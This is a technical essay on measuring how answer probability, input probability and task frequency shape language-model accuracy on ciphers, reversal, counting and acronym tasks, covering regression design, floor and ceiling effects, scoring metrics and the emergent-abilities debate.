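The effect of input probability can also differ between models. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the birthdays of public figures in four sets, from often mentioned to rarely mentioned. Every set had the same 100 dates as answers, so output probability could not explain differences in accuracy between the sets. Accuracy ranged from 9% to 99% for GPT-3.5 and from 23% to 99% for GPT-4, so the gap narrowed from 90 points to 76. When counting words, GPT-4 did slightly better with common words and GPT-3.5 did slightly better with rare ones.

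### What the matched datasets hold constant

For their main tests, McCoy and colleagues built sets of 100 sentences that differed in output probability but had about equally likely inputs. In the reversal task, the model receives a sentence with its words in reverse order and has to restore the original order. The table gives the average log probability for each set, measured with GPT-2 in nats.

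| Task | Answers | Output log probability | Input log probability | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 decoding | High | −58.4 | −302.6 | 46.4 | 19.7 |
| | Medium | −86.3 | −304.5 | 46.8 | 19.7 |
| | Low | −144.5 | −306.9 | 46.8 | 19.7 |
| Pig Latin decoding | High | −62.5 | −256.3 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| | Medium | −86.9 | −256.6 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| | Low | −132.3 | −258.2 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
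| Reversal | High | −58.4 | −140.6 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| | Medium | −86.3 | −149.7 | 20.1 | 19.7 |
| | Low | −144.5 | −148.4 | 20.1 | 19.7 |

Within each task, the average number of characters was also the same in all three sets. For rot-13, the inputs differ by 4.3 nats between the high and low sets, and the answers differ by 86.1 nats. Even if a nat of input probability mattered as much as a nat of output probability, the inputs would account for only about 5% of the combined effect.

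Input probability is less closely matched for reversal. Between the high and medium sets, the inputs differ by 9.1 nats in log probability and the answers by 27.9, so input probability could explain part of the difference in accuracy between them. It can't explain the further drop in accuracy from medium to low, because the inputs become slightly more likely while the answers become 58.2 nats less likely.

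However, the inputs have similar probabilities under GPT-2, and they might not under a larger model. GPT-2 gives the rot-13 text a log probability of about −3.1 nats per character, close to the −3.3 of a random choice among 26 letters, so it can barely use any pattern in the cipher. A model that reads rot-13 fluently could predict the next enciphered word from the previous ones. It would assign a much higher probability to an enciphered natural sentence than to an enciphered shuffled one, so its input and output probabilities would be almost the same variable. Where log probabilities are available, researchers should therefore use every tested model to score both the inputs and the answers.

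The logistic regressions that McCoy and colleagues ran also included input log probability and the input and output lengths as predictors. When predictors are collinear, meaning that one is largely predictable from the others, the standard errors of their coefficients grow. The usual measure of this is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. Collinearity multiplies the standard error of that predictor's coefficient by the square root of this factor. McCoy and colleagues treated values above 5 as excessive. For output probability in rot-13 decoding, the value was below 1.6, so the standard error was at most 1.3 times what it would have been with uncorrelated predictors.

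On the same items, the predictors can be more collinear for one model than for another. In reversal, the variance inflation factor for output probability was about 1.7 for GPT-3.5 but 3.33 for GPT-4. The likely reason is that logistic regression gives the most weight to items that a model gets right about half the time, so the effective sample changes with accuracy. GPT-4 restored 97% of the likely sentences and 53% of the unlikely ones, and an item with a 97% chance of success has less than an eighth of the weight of one with a 53% chance. A study of several model sizes should report the factor for each model, because a dataset that separates the predictors well for a small model may not do so for a large one.

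### Article swapping and counting

In the article-swapping task, the model has to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, which turns "even for moment a" into "even for a moment". GPT-4 was right 83% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 2% of the time when it was a shuffled one. But the input and the answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so their probabilities are strongly correlated. Both had variance inflation factors above 10, so McCoy and colleagues dropped input probability from the regression. The coefficient for output probability was highly significant for both models, but it measures the combined effect of input and output probability.

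To separate the two, they tested four versions of the task on their high-probability sentences. In two versions the model unscrambled a sentence, and in the other two it scrambled one.

| Input | Answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "even for moment a" | normal sentence | 65% | 83% |
| "even a for moment" | normal sentence | 32% | 62% |
| normal sentence | "even for moment a" | 23% | 57% |
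| normal sentence | "even a for moment" | 1% | 5% |

McCoy and colleagues concluded that output probability was mainly responsible, since both models did best when the answer was a normal sentence and worst when the input was a normal sentence. The averages support this conclusion, but by a small margin. GPT-4 averages about 41 points higher on the two versions with a normal answer than on the two with a scrambled answer. It also averages about 36 points higher on the two versions with "even for moment a" than on the two with "even a for moment", so the type of scrambling matters nearly as much as whether the answer is a normal sentence. McCoy and colleagues noted that "even a for moment" seemed harder to process.

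The type of scrambling affects GPT-4 more in the answer than in the input, which fits their conclusion. Changing it lowers accuracy by 52 points when the model writes the scrambled text and by 21 when it reads it. For GPT-3.5 the drops are 22 and 33 points, but its accuracy in the hardest version was 1% and could hardly have fallen further. Four versions are also too few to separate the direction of the swap from an interaction between the other two differences. Article swapping is therefore a poor choice for comparing output-probability effects across model sizes.

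Counting raises a different problem, because small numbers are both more common in text and easier to count to. McCoy and colleagues looked for numbers up to 100 that appear at least twice as often as each of the two numbers below and the two above. They found twelve, including 30, 45 and 100, and compared accuracy on each common number n with accuracy on n − 2, n − 1, n + 1 and n + 2. These neighbours average n, so if longer lists lower accuracy at a steady rate, the effect of length cancels out. Both models were more accurate on the common numbers, whether they counted words or characters (p < 10⁻¹⁵ in all four cases).

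This comparison controls well for list length, but all twelve common numbers are multiples of 5. A model that estimated the length of a list and rounded to the nearest multiple of 5 would be right on 30 and wrong on 29. This would fit the Bayesian account, in which the model favors the more common number when the length is uncertain. But a habit of rounding could also come from the way people report estimates, and the comparison can't distinguish that habit from a general sensitivity to frequency.

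### Encoding against decoding

Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 places twice returns it to where it started. Decoding turns unlikely text into likely text, and encoding does the reverse. On the high-probability sentences, GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding and 21% when encoding, and GPT-3.5 got 21% and 2%. McCoy and colleagues argue that a model will do better at decoding if output probability has more influence on accuracy, and better at encoding if input probability does. Both models did better at decoding, so output probability must matter more.

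The argument leaves out output length. A decoded sentence averages 19.7 tokens and an encoded one 46.4, because tokenizers split unfamiliar strings into small pieces. If every token has the same, independent chance of being right, 51% accuracy over 19.7 tokens means 96.6% per token, which gives 20% accuracy over 46.4 tokens. The same calculation predicts 2.5% for GPT-3.5. The observed figures were 21% and 2%, so token count alone could produce the whole asymmetry.

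A model could make more mistakes on the less probable text because it has more tokens, even if probability itself had no effect on accuracy. This doesn't refute the argument, because errors may not arise token by token. The two texts have the same number of characters, so if errors are equally likely for each character, length explains none of the difference. Token count is also partly a consequence of improbability. The effect of task frequency is uncertain too, because the letter mapping is the same in both directions but training text may contain more examples of one direction than the other.

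Reversal is a better test because it is also its own inverse and its inputs and outputs have about 20 tokens each, so token count can't explain differences in accuracy. GPT-4 scored 97% when restoring normal sentences and 86% when reversing them, and GPT-3.5 scored 74% and 46%.

Comparing encoding with decoding measures only how much more output probability matters than input probability. Moving from encoding to decoding raises the output's log probability by 82.2 nats and lowers the input's by the same amount. The log-odds of a correct answer therefore change by 82.2 × (β_O − β_I), where β_O and β_I are the changes in log-odds per nat of output and input log probability. For GPT-4 the log-odds rise by 1.66, so β_O exceeds β_I by about 0.020 per nat. The two slopes could be 0.020 and 0, or 0.050 and 0.030. If the difference between them varies between two model sizes, either slope could have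 changed.

### Grammar and memorised text

The low-probability sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", are shuffled, so they are ungrammatical as well as unlikely. A model might fail on them because it tends to write grammatical English, regardless of how probable the words are.

The medium set helps separate these explanations. McCoy and colleagues chose its replacement words with another language model, RoBERTa, and kept only sentences that were still grammatical. The step from high to medium (27.9 nats) therefore changes the words while keeping the sentences grammatical, and the step from medium to low (58.2 nats) reorders the medium set's words. A study of model size should report the two steps separately rather than fit a single slope across all three sets, because larger models might improve on unusual words but not on broken grammar, or the reverse.

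Grammar can't fully explain the output effect. It plays no part in counting or in the acronym task, where every answer is a single word from a pronouncing dictionary. On the acronym task, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 39% on the most likely answers to 18% on the least likely, and GPT-4's fell from 76% to 67%. Grammar also can't explain the errors on sentences with one changed word, such as "code" for "come", because those sentences were still grammatical.

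To test the effect of grammar directly, a researcher could compare shuffled sentences made of common words with grammatical sentences made of rare words, choosing both groups to have the same average log probability, say −110 nats. Any difference in accuracy between the groups would then be due to something other than total probability. The researcher could also shuffle each sentence many times and compare accuracy on the most and least likely shuffles. This would vary probability while keeping the words the same and the sentences ungrammatical.

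Memorisation is harder to rule out. A model trained on a sentence may reproduce it from a few decoded words, and natural sentences are more likely to appear in the training text than shuffled ones. To reduce this risk, McCoy and colleagues used only news articles published between 2 and 16 June 2023. They added that prior exposure would not undermine their conclusions, because they wanted the natural sentences to be likely.

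That reply works for a claim about one model, but a comparison across sizes requires the models to have had equal exposure to the test material. Any model trained on later web text may have had the articles in its training data, and the test items are also online. If the larger model has memorised more of the articles, its accuracy rises mainly on the high-probability set and its gap widens. If it has memorised the test items, its accuracy could rise on all three sets. The safest approach is to write or collect new sentences that postdate every tested model's training data, and then score their probabilities.

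A model might also do better on likely answers because it has memorised the enciphered forms of common words. If so, the gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers should be small for a rare shift, where even common words are unfamiliar in enciphered form. The Bayesian explanation, in which noisy estimates cause the gap, predicts a larger gap for a rare shift than for a common one, as long as accuracy is not near zero. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview did worse on the rarer rot-12 than on rot-13 only when the answers were less likely. This fits the Bayesian prediction, although accuracy near 100% on the likely answers could produce the same pattern.

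### Comparing variants of a task

Researchers usually study task frequency by changing one rule of a familiar task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on default and "counterfactual" versions of 11 tasks. For example, they asked what Python code would output if list positions were numbered from 1 instead of 0. The models often solved some of the counterfactual problems but consistently did worse on them than on the default ones. McCoy and colleagues treat the distinction between default and counterfactual tasks as a special case of task frequency, because some tasks, such as linear functions, have common and rare variants but no default.

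A variant can be harder than the original as well as rarer, though, or the model may misunderstand the changed rule. A dispute of this kind arose over analogy problems that use a rearranged alphabet, which two commentaries cited as evidence against earlier claims about analogical reasoning in language models. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models can solve these problems. A low score on a rare variant is therefore weak evidence about the effect of frequency unless the study controls for difficulty.

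Sorting tasks help separate the effect of task frequency from the difficulty of the task itself. In web text, "in alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as "in reverse alphabetical order", and GPT-4 scored 80% on alphabetical sorting and 32% on reverse alphabetical sorting. For numbers, descending order is only about 1.5 times as common as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80% on descending and 82% on ascending. If reversing an order were hard in itself, accuracy should also have differed between the two numerical orders.

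The variants of Pig Latin are also about equally hard, because they differ only in the syllable added to words that begin with a vowel. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated English into these variants, accuracy rose with the variant's frequency (p < 10⁻⁶ and p < 10⁻⁸). When they translated back into English, the effect was not significant for either model (p = 0.27 and p = 0.11). McCoy and colleagues suggest that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than writing one. But translating into a rare variant also produces less familiar text, whereas translating back always produces ordinary English. Output probability may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of task frequency, if the GPT-2 scores used in the regression did not fully control for it.

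### A crossed design

The most reliable way to separate output probability, input probability and task frequency is to test every combination of their levels. In this crossed design, likely and unlikely answers occur equally often with each kind of input and each variant of the task, so the three factors are uncorrelated.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, came close to separating these effects with shift ciphers. They enciphered seven-letter words from five probability bins at all 25 shifts, so every shift had the same answers. They prompted GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode one letter at a time. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on the probability of the answer. Their regression for GPT-4 included the log probabilities of input and output, the frequency of the shift, and two measures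 of difficulty. These were the shift itself and the smaller of the shift and 26 minus the shift, since a model can also decode by moving forward through the alphabet. A shift of 13 is the hardest by the second measure, yet accuracy rose sharply there, which is good evidence that task frequency affects accuracy.

The study used three models from different developers and did not compare sizes. The regression included input probability as a predictor, but the design did not vary it separately, and enciphered words are almost always very unlikely. The regression also had no interaction terms, so it could not test whether output probability matters more for rare shifts. The most likely answers were real words such as "mariner" and the least likely were strings such as "xcbrouw", so probability varied together with whether the answer was a real word.

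The acronym task is better suited to crossing all three factors, because the answer shares no words with the input. McCoy and colleagues spelled RESPOND with the first letters of one list ("revolve edifice scrappy ...") and the second letters of another ("prequel leaping ascetic ..."). They could also make either kind of list from common or rare words. They varied the answer, the input words and the task one at a time, and the variance inflation factors were close to 1. But changing one factor at a time can't show whether a rare answer reduces accuracy more when the task or the input is also rare.

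A crossed version would have eight cells, combining three factors: the task (first or second letters), the input words (common or rare), and the answers (common or rare). Every answer would appear with both tasks and both kinds of input. McCoy and colleagues used 1,000 examples per condition, which gives GPT-4's 9-point gap a standard error of about 2 points. With 100 examples per condition, the standard error would be over 6 points. At 1,000 examples per cell, the crossed version would need 8,000 prompts for each model.

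Every model should get the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. Researchers should run a pilot to find a rare task variant that every model sometimes gets right, rather than drop the conditions where small models fail. Dropping those conditions would mean that the averages for different model sizes came from different mixtures of tasks. Asking for second letters may be too hard to serve as the rare variant, since GPT-4 answered correctly only 3% of the time.

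For the regression, let O and I be the log probabilities of the answer and the input, each minus its average over the test. Let T be −½ for the common task and +½ for the rare one, and let S be the base-10 logarithm of the model's parameter count, minus its average over the models. The log-odds of a correct answer are then

α + β_O·O + β_I·I + β_T·T + β_OI·O·I + β_OT·O·T + β_IT·I·T
+ S·(γ₀ + γ_O·O + γ_I·I + γ_T·T + γ_OI·O·I + γ_OT·O·T + γ_IT·I·T) + u.

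The last term, u, is a random intercept that gives each answer word its own baseline. Because O and I are centred, each lower-order coefficient describes the effect at average probabilities, midway between the two tasks.

The question about size depends on γ_O, the change in the probability slope when the number of parameters increases tenfold. If β_O is 0.030 and γ_O is −0.010, the slope falls from 0.030 per nat in a model of average size to 0.020 in one ten times as large. Neither β_O, the average effect of output probability, nor γ₀, the overall gain in accuracy with size, measures this change. If larger models have learned the rare task, γ_T captures that improvement. When the unlikely answers come mostly from the rare task, a model without γ_T would attribute the improvement to γ_O, which is the mistake in the careless test described earlier.

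The coefficient γ_OT shows whether the change in slope depends on the task. Suppose γ_O is −0.010 and γ_OT is −0.020. For each tenfold increase in model size, the slope changes by −0.010 + 0.010 = 0 on the common task and by −0.010 − 0.010 = −0.020 on the rare task. Sensitivity to output probability therefore declines only on the rare task, and reporting γ_O alone would wrongly suggest that it declines on both.

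## How floors and ceilings hide or exaggerate a gap

The regression above works in log-odds, but most published comparisons report accuracy, which can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. A model that gets almost everything wrong or almost everything right therefore shows only a small absolute gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely answers, however strongly output probability affects it.

### One sensitivity at five levels of ability

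Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are m + 1 for likely answers and m − 1 for unlikely ones, where m represents the model's general ability at the task. The log-odds gap is then always 2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), converts log-odds to accuracy.

| Midpoint m | Likely answers | Unlikely answers | Absolute gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
| −2 | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22 |
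| 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46 |
| +2 | 95.3% | 73.1% | 22 |
| +4 | 99.3% | 95.3% | 4 |

If the rows were five models in order of size, the absolute gap would grow from 4 points to 46 and then shrink back to 4, even though sensitivity stayed the same. A researcher who tested only the three smallest models would see the gap widen, and one who tested only the three largest would see it narrow.

For a log-odds gap of d, the absolute gap is

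sinh(d/2) / (cosh(m) + cosh(d/2)).

The gap is largest at m = 0 and shrinks symmetrically on either side. Far from 0, each further unit away from it reduces the gap by about 63%.

Accuracy in real tests is often at the bottom of this curve. McCoy and colleagues tried two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, but left them out of the main experiments because they scored 0% on most tasks. Google's Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on shift ciphers at every level of output probability, which is weak evidence that it is insensitive to output probability. If its true accuracies were 1% on high-probability outputs and 0.15% on low-probability ones, a log-odds gap of 1.9, a test with 100 sentences per condition would give 0% in both conditions about a third of the time.

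### How exact-match scoring steepens the curve

If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, its exact-match accuracy on N-token answers is p^N. Over 20 tokens, per-token accuracies of 99% and 97% give exact-match accuracies of 82% and 54%, while 90% and 88% give 12% and 8%. A 2-point gap per token therefore becomes 27 points in the first case and 4 in the second, because the slope of p^N, which is N × p^(N−1), is 16.5 at 99% but 2.7 at 90%.

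But the two pairs also differ in sensitivity. An accuracy of 97% means three times as many errors as 99%, while 88% means only 1.2 times as many as 90%. The next table isolates the effect of scoring by keeping the per-token log-odds gap at 1 and raising only general ability.

| Per-token accuracy, likely and unlikely | Per-token gap (points) | Exact-match accuracy, likely and unlikely | Exact-match gap (points) |
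|---|---|---|---|
| 81.8% and 62.2% | 20 | 1.8% and 0.0% | 2 |
| 92.4% and 81.8% | 11 | 20.6% and 1.8% | 19 |
| 97.1% and 92.4% | 5 | 55.2% and 20.6% | 35 |
| 98.9% and 97.1% | 2 | 80.2% and 55.2% | 25 |
| 99.6% and 98.9% | 1 | 92.2% and 80.2% | 12 |

The gap in per-token accuracy shrinks at every step, but for the same models, the gap in exact-match accuracy grows over the first three rows before it shrinks.

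Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, tested the token-level side of this argument by measuring how often the correct next token was the model's first choice, using 24 models from four families. The negative logarithm of that share fell with model size, following a power law. Requiring N correct tokens in a row multiplies the negative logarithm by N, so accuracy on long strings stays near zero for small models and then climbs quickly as model size increases, with a sharper climb for longer strings.

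Independence is only an approximation for ciphers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely rot-13 sentences perfectly, which under independence implies about 0.67 wrong tokens per sentence. But McCoy and colleagues found that its answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits from the correct sentence, which would mean about five edits per wrong token. That is the full length of an average token, yet wrong words usually share letters with the right ones ("impending" for "independent"), so the errors probably cluster in certain sentences. Clustering raises exact-match accuracy above p^N and makes the curve less steep than in the table.

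### The dispute over sudden abilities

This scoring effect is central to a dispute about emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire abruptly. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the metric. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case: an all-or-nothing score can jump even when the probability of a correct answer rises smoothly with size, and most of the jumps disappeared when the three researchers plotted continuous measures. They accepted that some discontinuities could be real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest version of the mechanism, in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of size and the benchmark records only whether that score has passed a threshold.

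Some jumps still appear when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) all began to improve at about the same training loss. This is good evidence that all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the jump, but the two continuous measures also have limits. The probability of the correct choice, for example, can't exceed 1, so it can flatten near the top, as accuracy can.

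*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also denies that the abilities "evaporate" under other metrics. Its example is four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. In log-odds, the steps between them are 0.7, 0.8 and 3.6. The last step is still far larger than the others, which could not happen if ability rose steadily along a logistic curve. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* itself reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures in small models. As late as October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergence as contested.

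As models get larger, accuracy usually rises later on unlikely answers than on likely ones. The gap opens when accuracy on likely answers rises and closes when accuracy on unlikely answers does. This temporary widening is expected whether the rise is a real change in the model or a product of the scoring.

### Guessing and unavoidable errors

So far the curve has run from 0% to 100%, but many tests have a narrower range. Let g be the accuracy that a model gets by guessing, and λ the share of items that even a perfect model would fail because of a wrong answer key, an ambiguous prompt or a limit on the length of the reply. Then

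accuracy = g + (1 − g − λ) / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The absolute gap shrinks in proportion to the range. With four options and no unavoidable errors, g is 25%, so the largest gap in the first table falls from 46 points to 35. Converting the raw accuracies to log-odds does not undo the distortion. The true log-odds gap is 2 throughout this table.

| Midpoint m | Apparent log-odds gap with g = 25%, λ = 0 | Apparent log-odds gap with g = 0, λ = 5% |
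|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 1.57 | 1.89 |
| +4 | 1.99 | 0.56 |

A guessing floor makes larger models look more sensitive to output probability than smaller ones, and a ceiling of unavoidable errors makes them look less sensitive. If the guessing rate g and the rate of unavoidable errors λ are known, the researcher can include them in the regression. This works poorly close to the floor. At m = −4 with g = 25%, accuracy is 28.6% on high-probability outputs and 25.5% on low-probability ones. With 100 items per condition, each accuracy has a standard error of over 4 points, which is larger than the gap between them.

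A model is very unlikely to guess a 99-character sentence by chance, so g is practically zero for ciphers. Counting is different because a model that guesses tends to guess likely answers. McCoy and colleagues found that several models' counting accuracy spiked at multiples of 10. A model that can't count at all and answers every question with a random multiple of 10 up to 100 would be right 10% of the time when the list has 10, 20 or 30 words, and never when it has 9, 21 or 29. It would have a 10-point gap with no ability to count. Here the floor exaggerates the gap instead of hiding it, and the gap would vanish as the model learned to count.

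Unavoidable errors can also fall mostly on unlikely answers. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on shift ciphers whose answers were random nonsense words. The model kept rechecking its answers because they weren't English, and often hit the token limit before giving one. It scored 0%, while Qwen2.5-32B, a non-reasoning model of the same size, decoded 8% of the nonsense texts at a shift of 3. QwQ-32B might have scored better with a higher limit, so the limit may account for some of its errors on unlikely answers.

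### Near the ceiling: harder items

The best example of a ceiling comes from the 2024 study of o1-preview by McCoy and colleagues. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason step by step before it answers. Users see the answer and the number of tokens in the reasoning, but not the reasoning.

Output probability still had a clear effect on o1's accuracy in all four tasks where it was varied: shift ciphers, Pig Latin, article swapping and reversal. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, while GPT-4's ranged from 13% to 51%. The gap was therefore 45 points for o1 and 38 for GPT-4, but with 100 sentences per condition, that 7-point difference has a standard error of about 8 points, so it isn't evidence that o1 is more sensitive. Floor and ceiling effects don't explain much of the difference either, because the midpoints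 of the two ranges, in log-odds, are about −0.9 for GPT-4 and +1.2 for o1, almost equally far from the centre (50% accuracy). The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of size, because o1 was a different kind of model.

To study the effect of task frequency, McCoy and colleagues compared models' accuracy on common and rare variants of five tasks: decoding shift ciphers, writing Pig Latin, forming acronyms, applying a linear function and sorting words. Earlier models did much better on the common variant of at least some of these tasks, but o1 scored about the same on both variants of each. The researchers warned that o1's high accuracy might be hiding a difference. Suppose a rare variant lowers the log-odds of success by 1. If the log-odds fall from 5 to 4, accuracy drops from 99.3% to 98.2%, which a test of 100 items per variant would usually miss. But a fall from 0.5 to −0.5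 cuts accuracy from 62% to 38%.

They therefore made two of the tasks harder. For sorting, they used lists in which every word began with the letter *i*, so that the model had to compare at least the second letters. o1 then did substantially better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order. For ciphers, they made the answers less likely, and o1 then did better on rot-13 than on rot-12.

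Harder items move accuracy away from the ceiling, but they also change what the test measures. Sorting by second letters is a different task from sorting by first letters, and the extra step may have been harder for o1 in reverse order. The cipher test kept the same rule but used less likely answers. The Bayesian account predicts that such answers strengthen the effect of task frequency, so they may have increased the effect as well as revealed it.

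This ambiguity does not affect the paper's claim that some cases are harder than others for language models, because a difference in any setting supports it, even if accuracy is at its ceiling elsewhere. Comparing models of different sizes requires knowing how large the difference is, so the shared items must range from easy enough for the smallest model to hard enough for the largest.

One way to build such a range is to lengthen the answers, which leaves the task's rule unchanged. If errors are independent, a model with per-token accuracies of 99.9% on likely answers and 99.7% on unlikely ones scores 98% and 94% on 20-token answers, but 82% and 55% on 200-token answers. The difference in log probability between likely and unlikely answers also grows with length, so the researcher should compare models at each length separately.

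### Reasoning length

McCoy and colleagues also measured difficulty by counting the tokens o1 used, a measure with no ceiling at 100%. On all four output-probability tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. For shift ciphers and acronyms, it also used far more on the rare variant than on the common one, although its accuracy on the two was nearly identical. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% for first letters and 99.9% for second letters. For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, token counts barely differed between variants.

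The acronym result is the most useful of these because accuracy had almost no room to vary. The reason for the extra tokens is less clear. A model may need more steps to find an answer, or it may find the answer quickly and then recheck it. Musawi and Lu saw the second behaviour in QwQ-32B and in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, both of which rechecked correct decodings because they made no sense in English. This extra reasoning still reflects sensitivity to output probability, but it doesn't mean the letters were harder to decipher.

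Token counts are also hard to compare between models, because one model may write longer explanations than another on every problem, and developers can change the typical length through training. Dividing the tokens used on unlikely answers by the tokens used on likely ones corrects for a model that writes proportionally more on every problem, but not for one that adds a fixed number of tokens to each. For example, if two models each need 100 extra tokens for an unlikely answer, but one uses 200 tokens on a likely answer and the other uses 1,000, their ratios are 1.5 and 1.1. This comparison also excludes models that answer without writing out their reasoning.

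### Near the floor: partial credit

At the other end of the scale, a measure of partial success can reveal an effect that exact match misses. McCoy and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 encode sentences in rot-13 and measured edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output. This test varied the probability of the input, not the output.

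| Input sentence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-3.5 edit distance | GPT-4 accuracy | GPT-4 edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 2% | 24.2 | 21% | 7.9 |
| Medium probability | 3% | 24.0 | 10% | 9.8 |
| Low probability | 5% | 38.5 | 11% | 10.4 |

Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy, which rose slightly on the less likely sentences. Measured by edit distance, however, the effect was significant for both models (p < 0.01). For GPT-3.5, the whole difference was between the medium and low sets, so shuffled word order hurt its performance but unusual words did not.

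Edit distance also showed progress on the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a keyboard. When McCoy and colleagues added a diagram of the keyboard to the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 0% to 1%, but its median edit distance fell from 18 to 8.

The drawback of edit distance is that it can hide a probability effect. In the sentences with one changed word, such as "code" for "come", the wrong but natural word was never more than two edits from the correct one. A model that restored the natural word every time would score 0%, yet its average edit distance would be 2 or less, even though that small error is the entire probability effect. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the choice of metric also depends on what counts as mastering the task. For example, one wrong letter makes a password useless but leaves a sentence readable.

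Musawi and Lu's experiments show how much the conclusion can depend on the kind of partial credit used. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 on 25 texts of natural English words and 25 of random nonsense words, at shifts of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Exact match was 0% almost everywhere, but the share of outputs with a correct first character was much higher. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

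| Model | Natural words | Random words | Absolute gap (points) | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0% | 7.3% | 3.7 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.5% | 18.0% | 8.5 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.2% | 23.5% | 4.7 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 49.0% | 42.5% | 6.5 | 0.26 |

In both families, the larger model has a wider absolute gap than the smaller one but nearly the same log-odds gap, as expected from the curve for models in the lower half of the range. However, the changes are small enough to be sampling noise. The figures also combine encoding with decoding, so the nonsense words are sometimes the answer and sometimes the input.

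The character error rate, which is roughly edit distance divided by length, does not show such a consistent pattern. At a shift of 3, with a prompt that left the format open, Llama 3.1 70B's character error rate was 7 points higher on random words than on natural ones, but Qwen2.5 32B's was 8 points lower. At a shift of 6, when Musawi and Lu asked for the answer alone, GPT-4o got 11% of natural texts and no random texts exactly right, yet its character error rate was higher on the natural texts (44% against 39%). This may be because a model that goes wrong on a natural text writes other English words, which share few letters with the correct ones, whereas on nonsense it continues letter by letter.

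### The probability of the correct answer

A researcher with access to log probabilities can avoid all-or-nothing scoring by measuring the probability the model assigns to the correct answer after the full task prompt. Sorting answers by this probability would be circular, but the researcher can validly use it to compare answers that a reference model has already sorted. It can distinguish a model that assigns the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand from one that assigns it one in a billion, though both would score 0% under all-or-nothing scoring.

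On a log scale, however, the gap in this measure is widest for the least able models and tends to shrink as ability grows. A model that can't use the ciphertext at all gives each answer roughly the probability it would have without the task. If that model's probabilities resembled GPT-2's, the likely and unlikely rot-13 sets would differ by about 86 nats. A perfect decoder gives every correct answer a probability near 1, so its gap is near 0. The accuracy gap, by contrast, starts near zero and widens at first. A shrinking gap in log probability shows that the model is using the input better, but its preference for likely text may not have weakened.

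The probability of an answer also doesn't determine whether the model will produce it. Yue and colleagues point out that a token with a probability of 0.28 may be the most likely token or the third most likely, depending on how the remaining probability is divided. They therefore argue that Schaeffer's explanation, which relies on the probability of the correct token, doesn't apply to greedy decoding (temperature 0), which McCoy and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For such tests, the share of positions where the correct token ranks first, given the correct text so far, tracks accuracy more closely and still gives partial credit.

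### Newer models

Few published results cover models more recent than o1-preview. Musawi and Lu tested DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on only one text of two nonsense words because its server was unstable. It decoded the text correctly but failed to encode it in five attempts. Each attempt had either one wrong letter or one pair of neighbouring letters in the wrong order, so its exact-match score was 0%, the same as that of a model that wrote gibberish. No tests of models released in 2026 on these tasks were found, though some may exist. Current reasoning models may well decode nearly all of the original 20-token sentences. If so, a new test would need longer or harder texts to measure any gap.

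## Absolute gaps, ratios and log-odds can disagree

The same accuracies can lead to different conclusions about whether the gap between likely and unlikely answers shrank, depending on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. The disagreement is worse when accuracies are near the floor or ceiling, but it also occurs in the middle of the range.

Let H be a model's accuracy on high-probability answers and L its accuracy on low-probability ones.

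| Measure | Formula | Stays the same when |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | H − L | both accuracies change by the same number of points |
| Accuracy ratio | H / L | both accuracies change by the same factor |
| Error ratio | (1 − L) / (1 − H) | both error rates change by the same factor |
| Log-odds gap | ln(H / (1 − H)) − ln(L / (1 − L)) | both odds of a correct answer change by the same factor |

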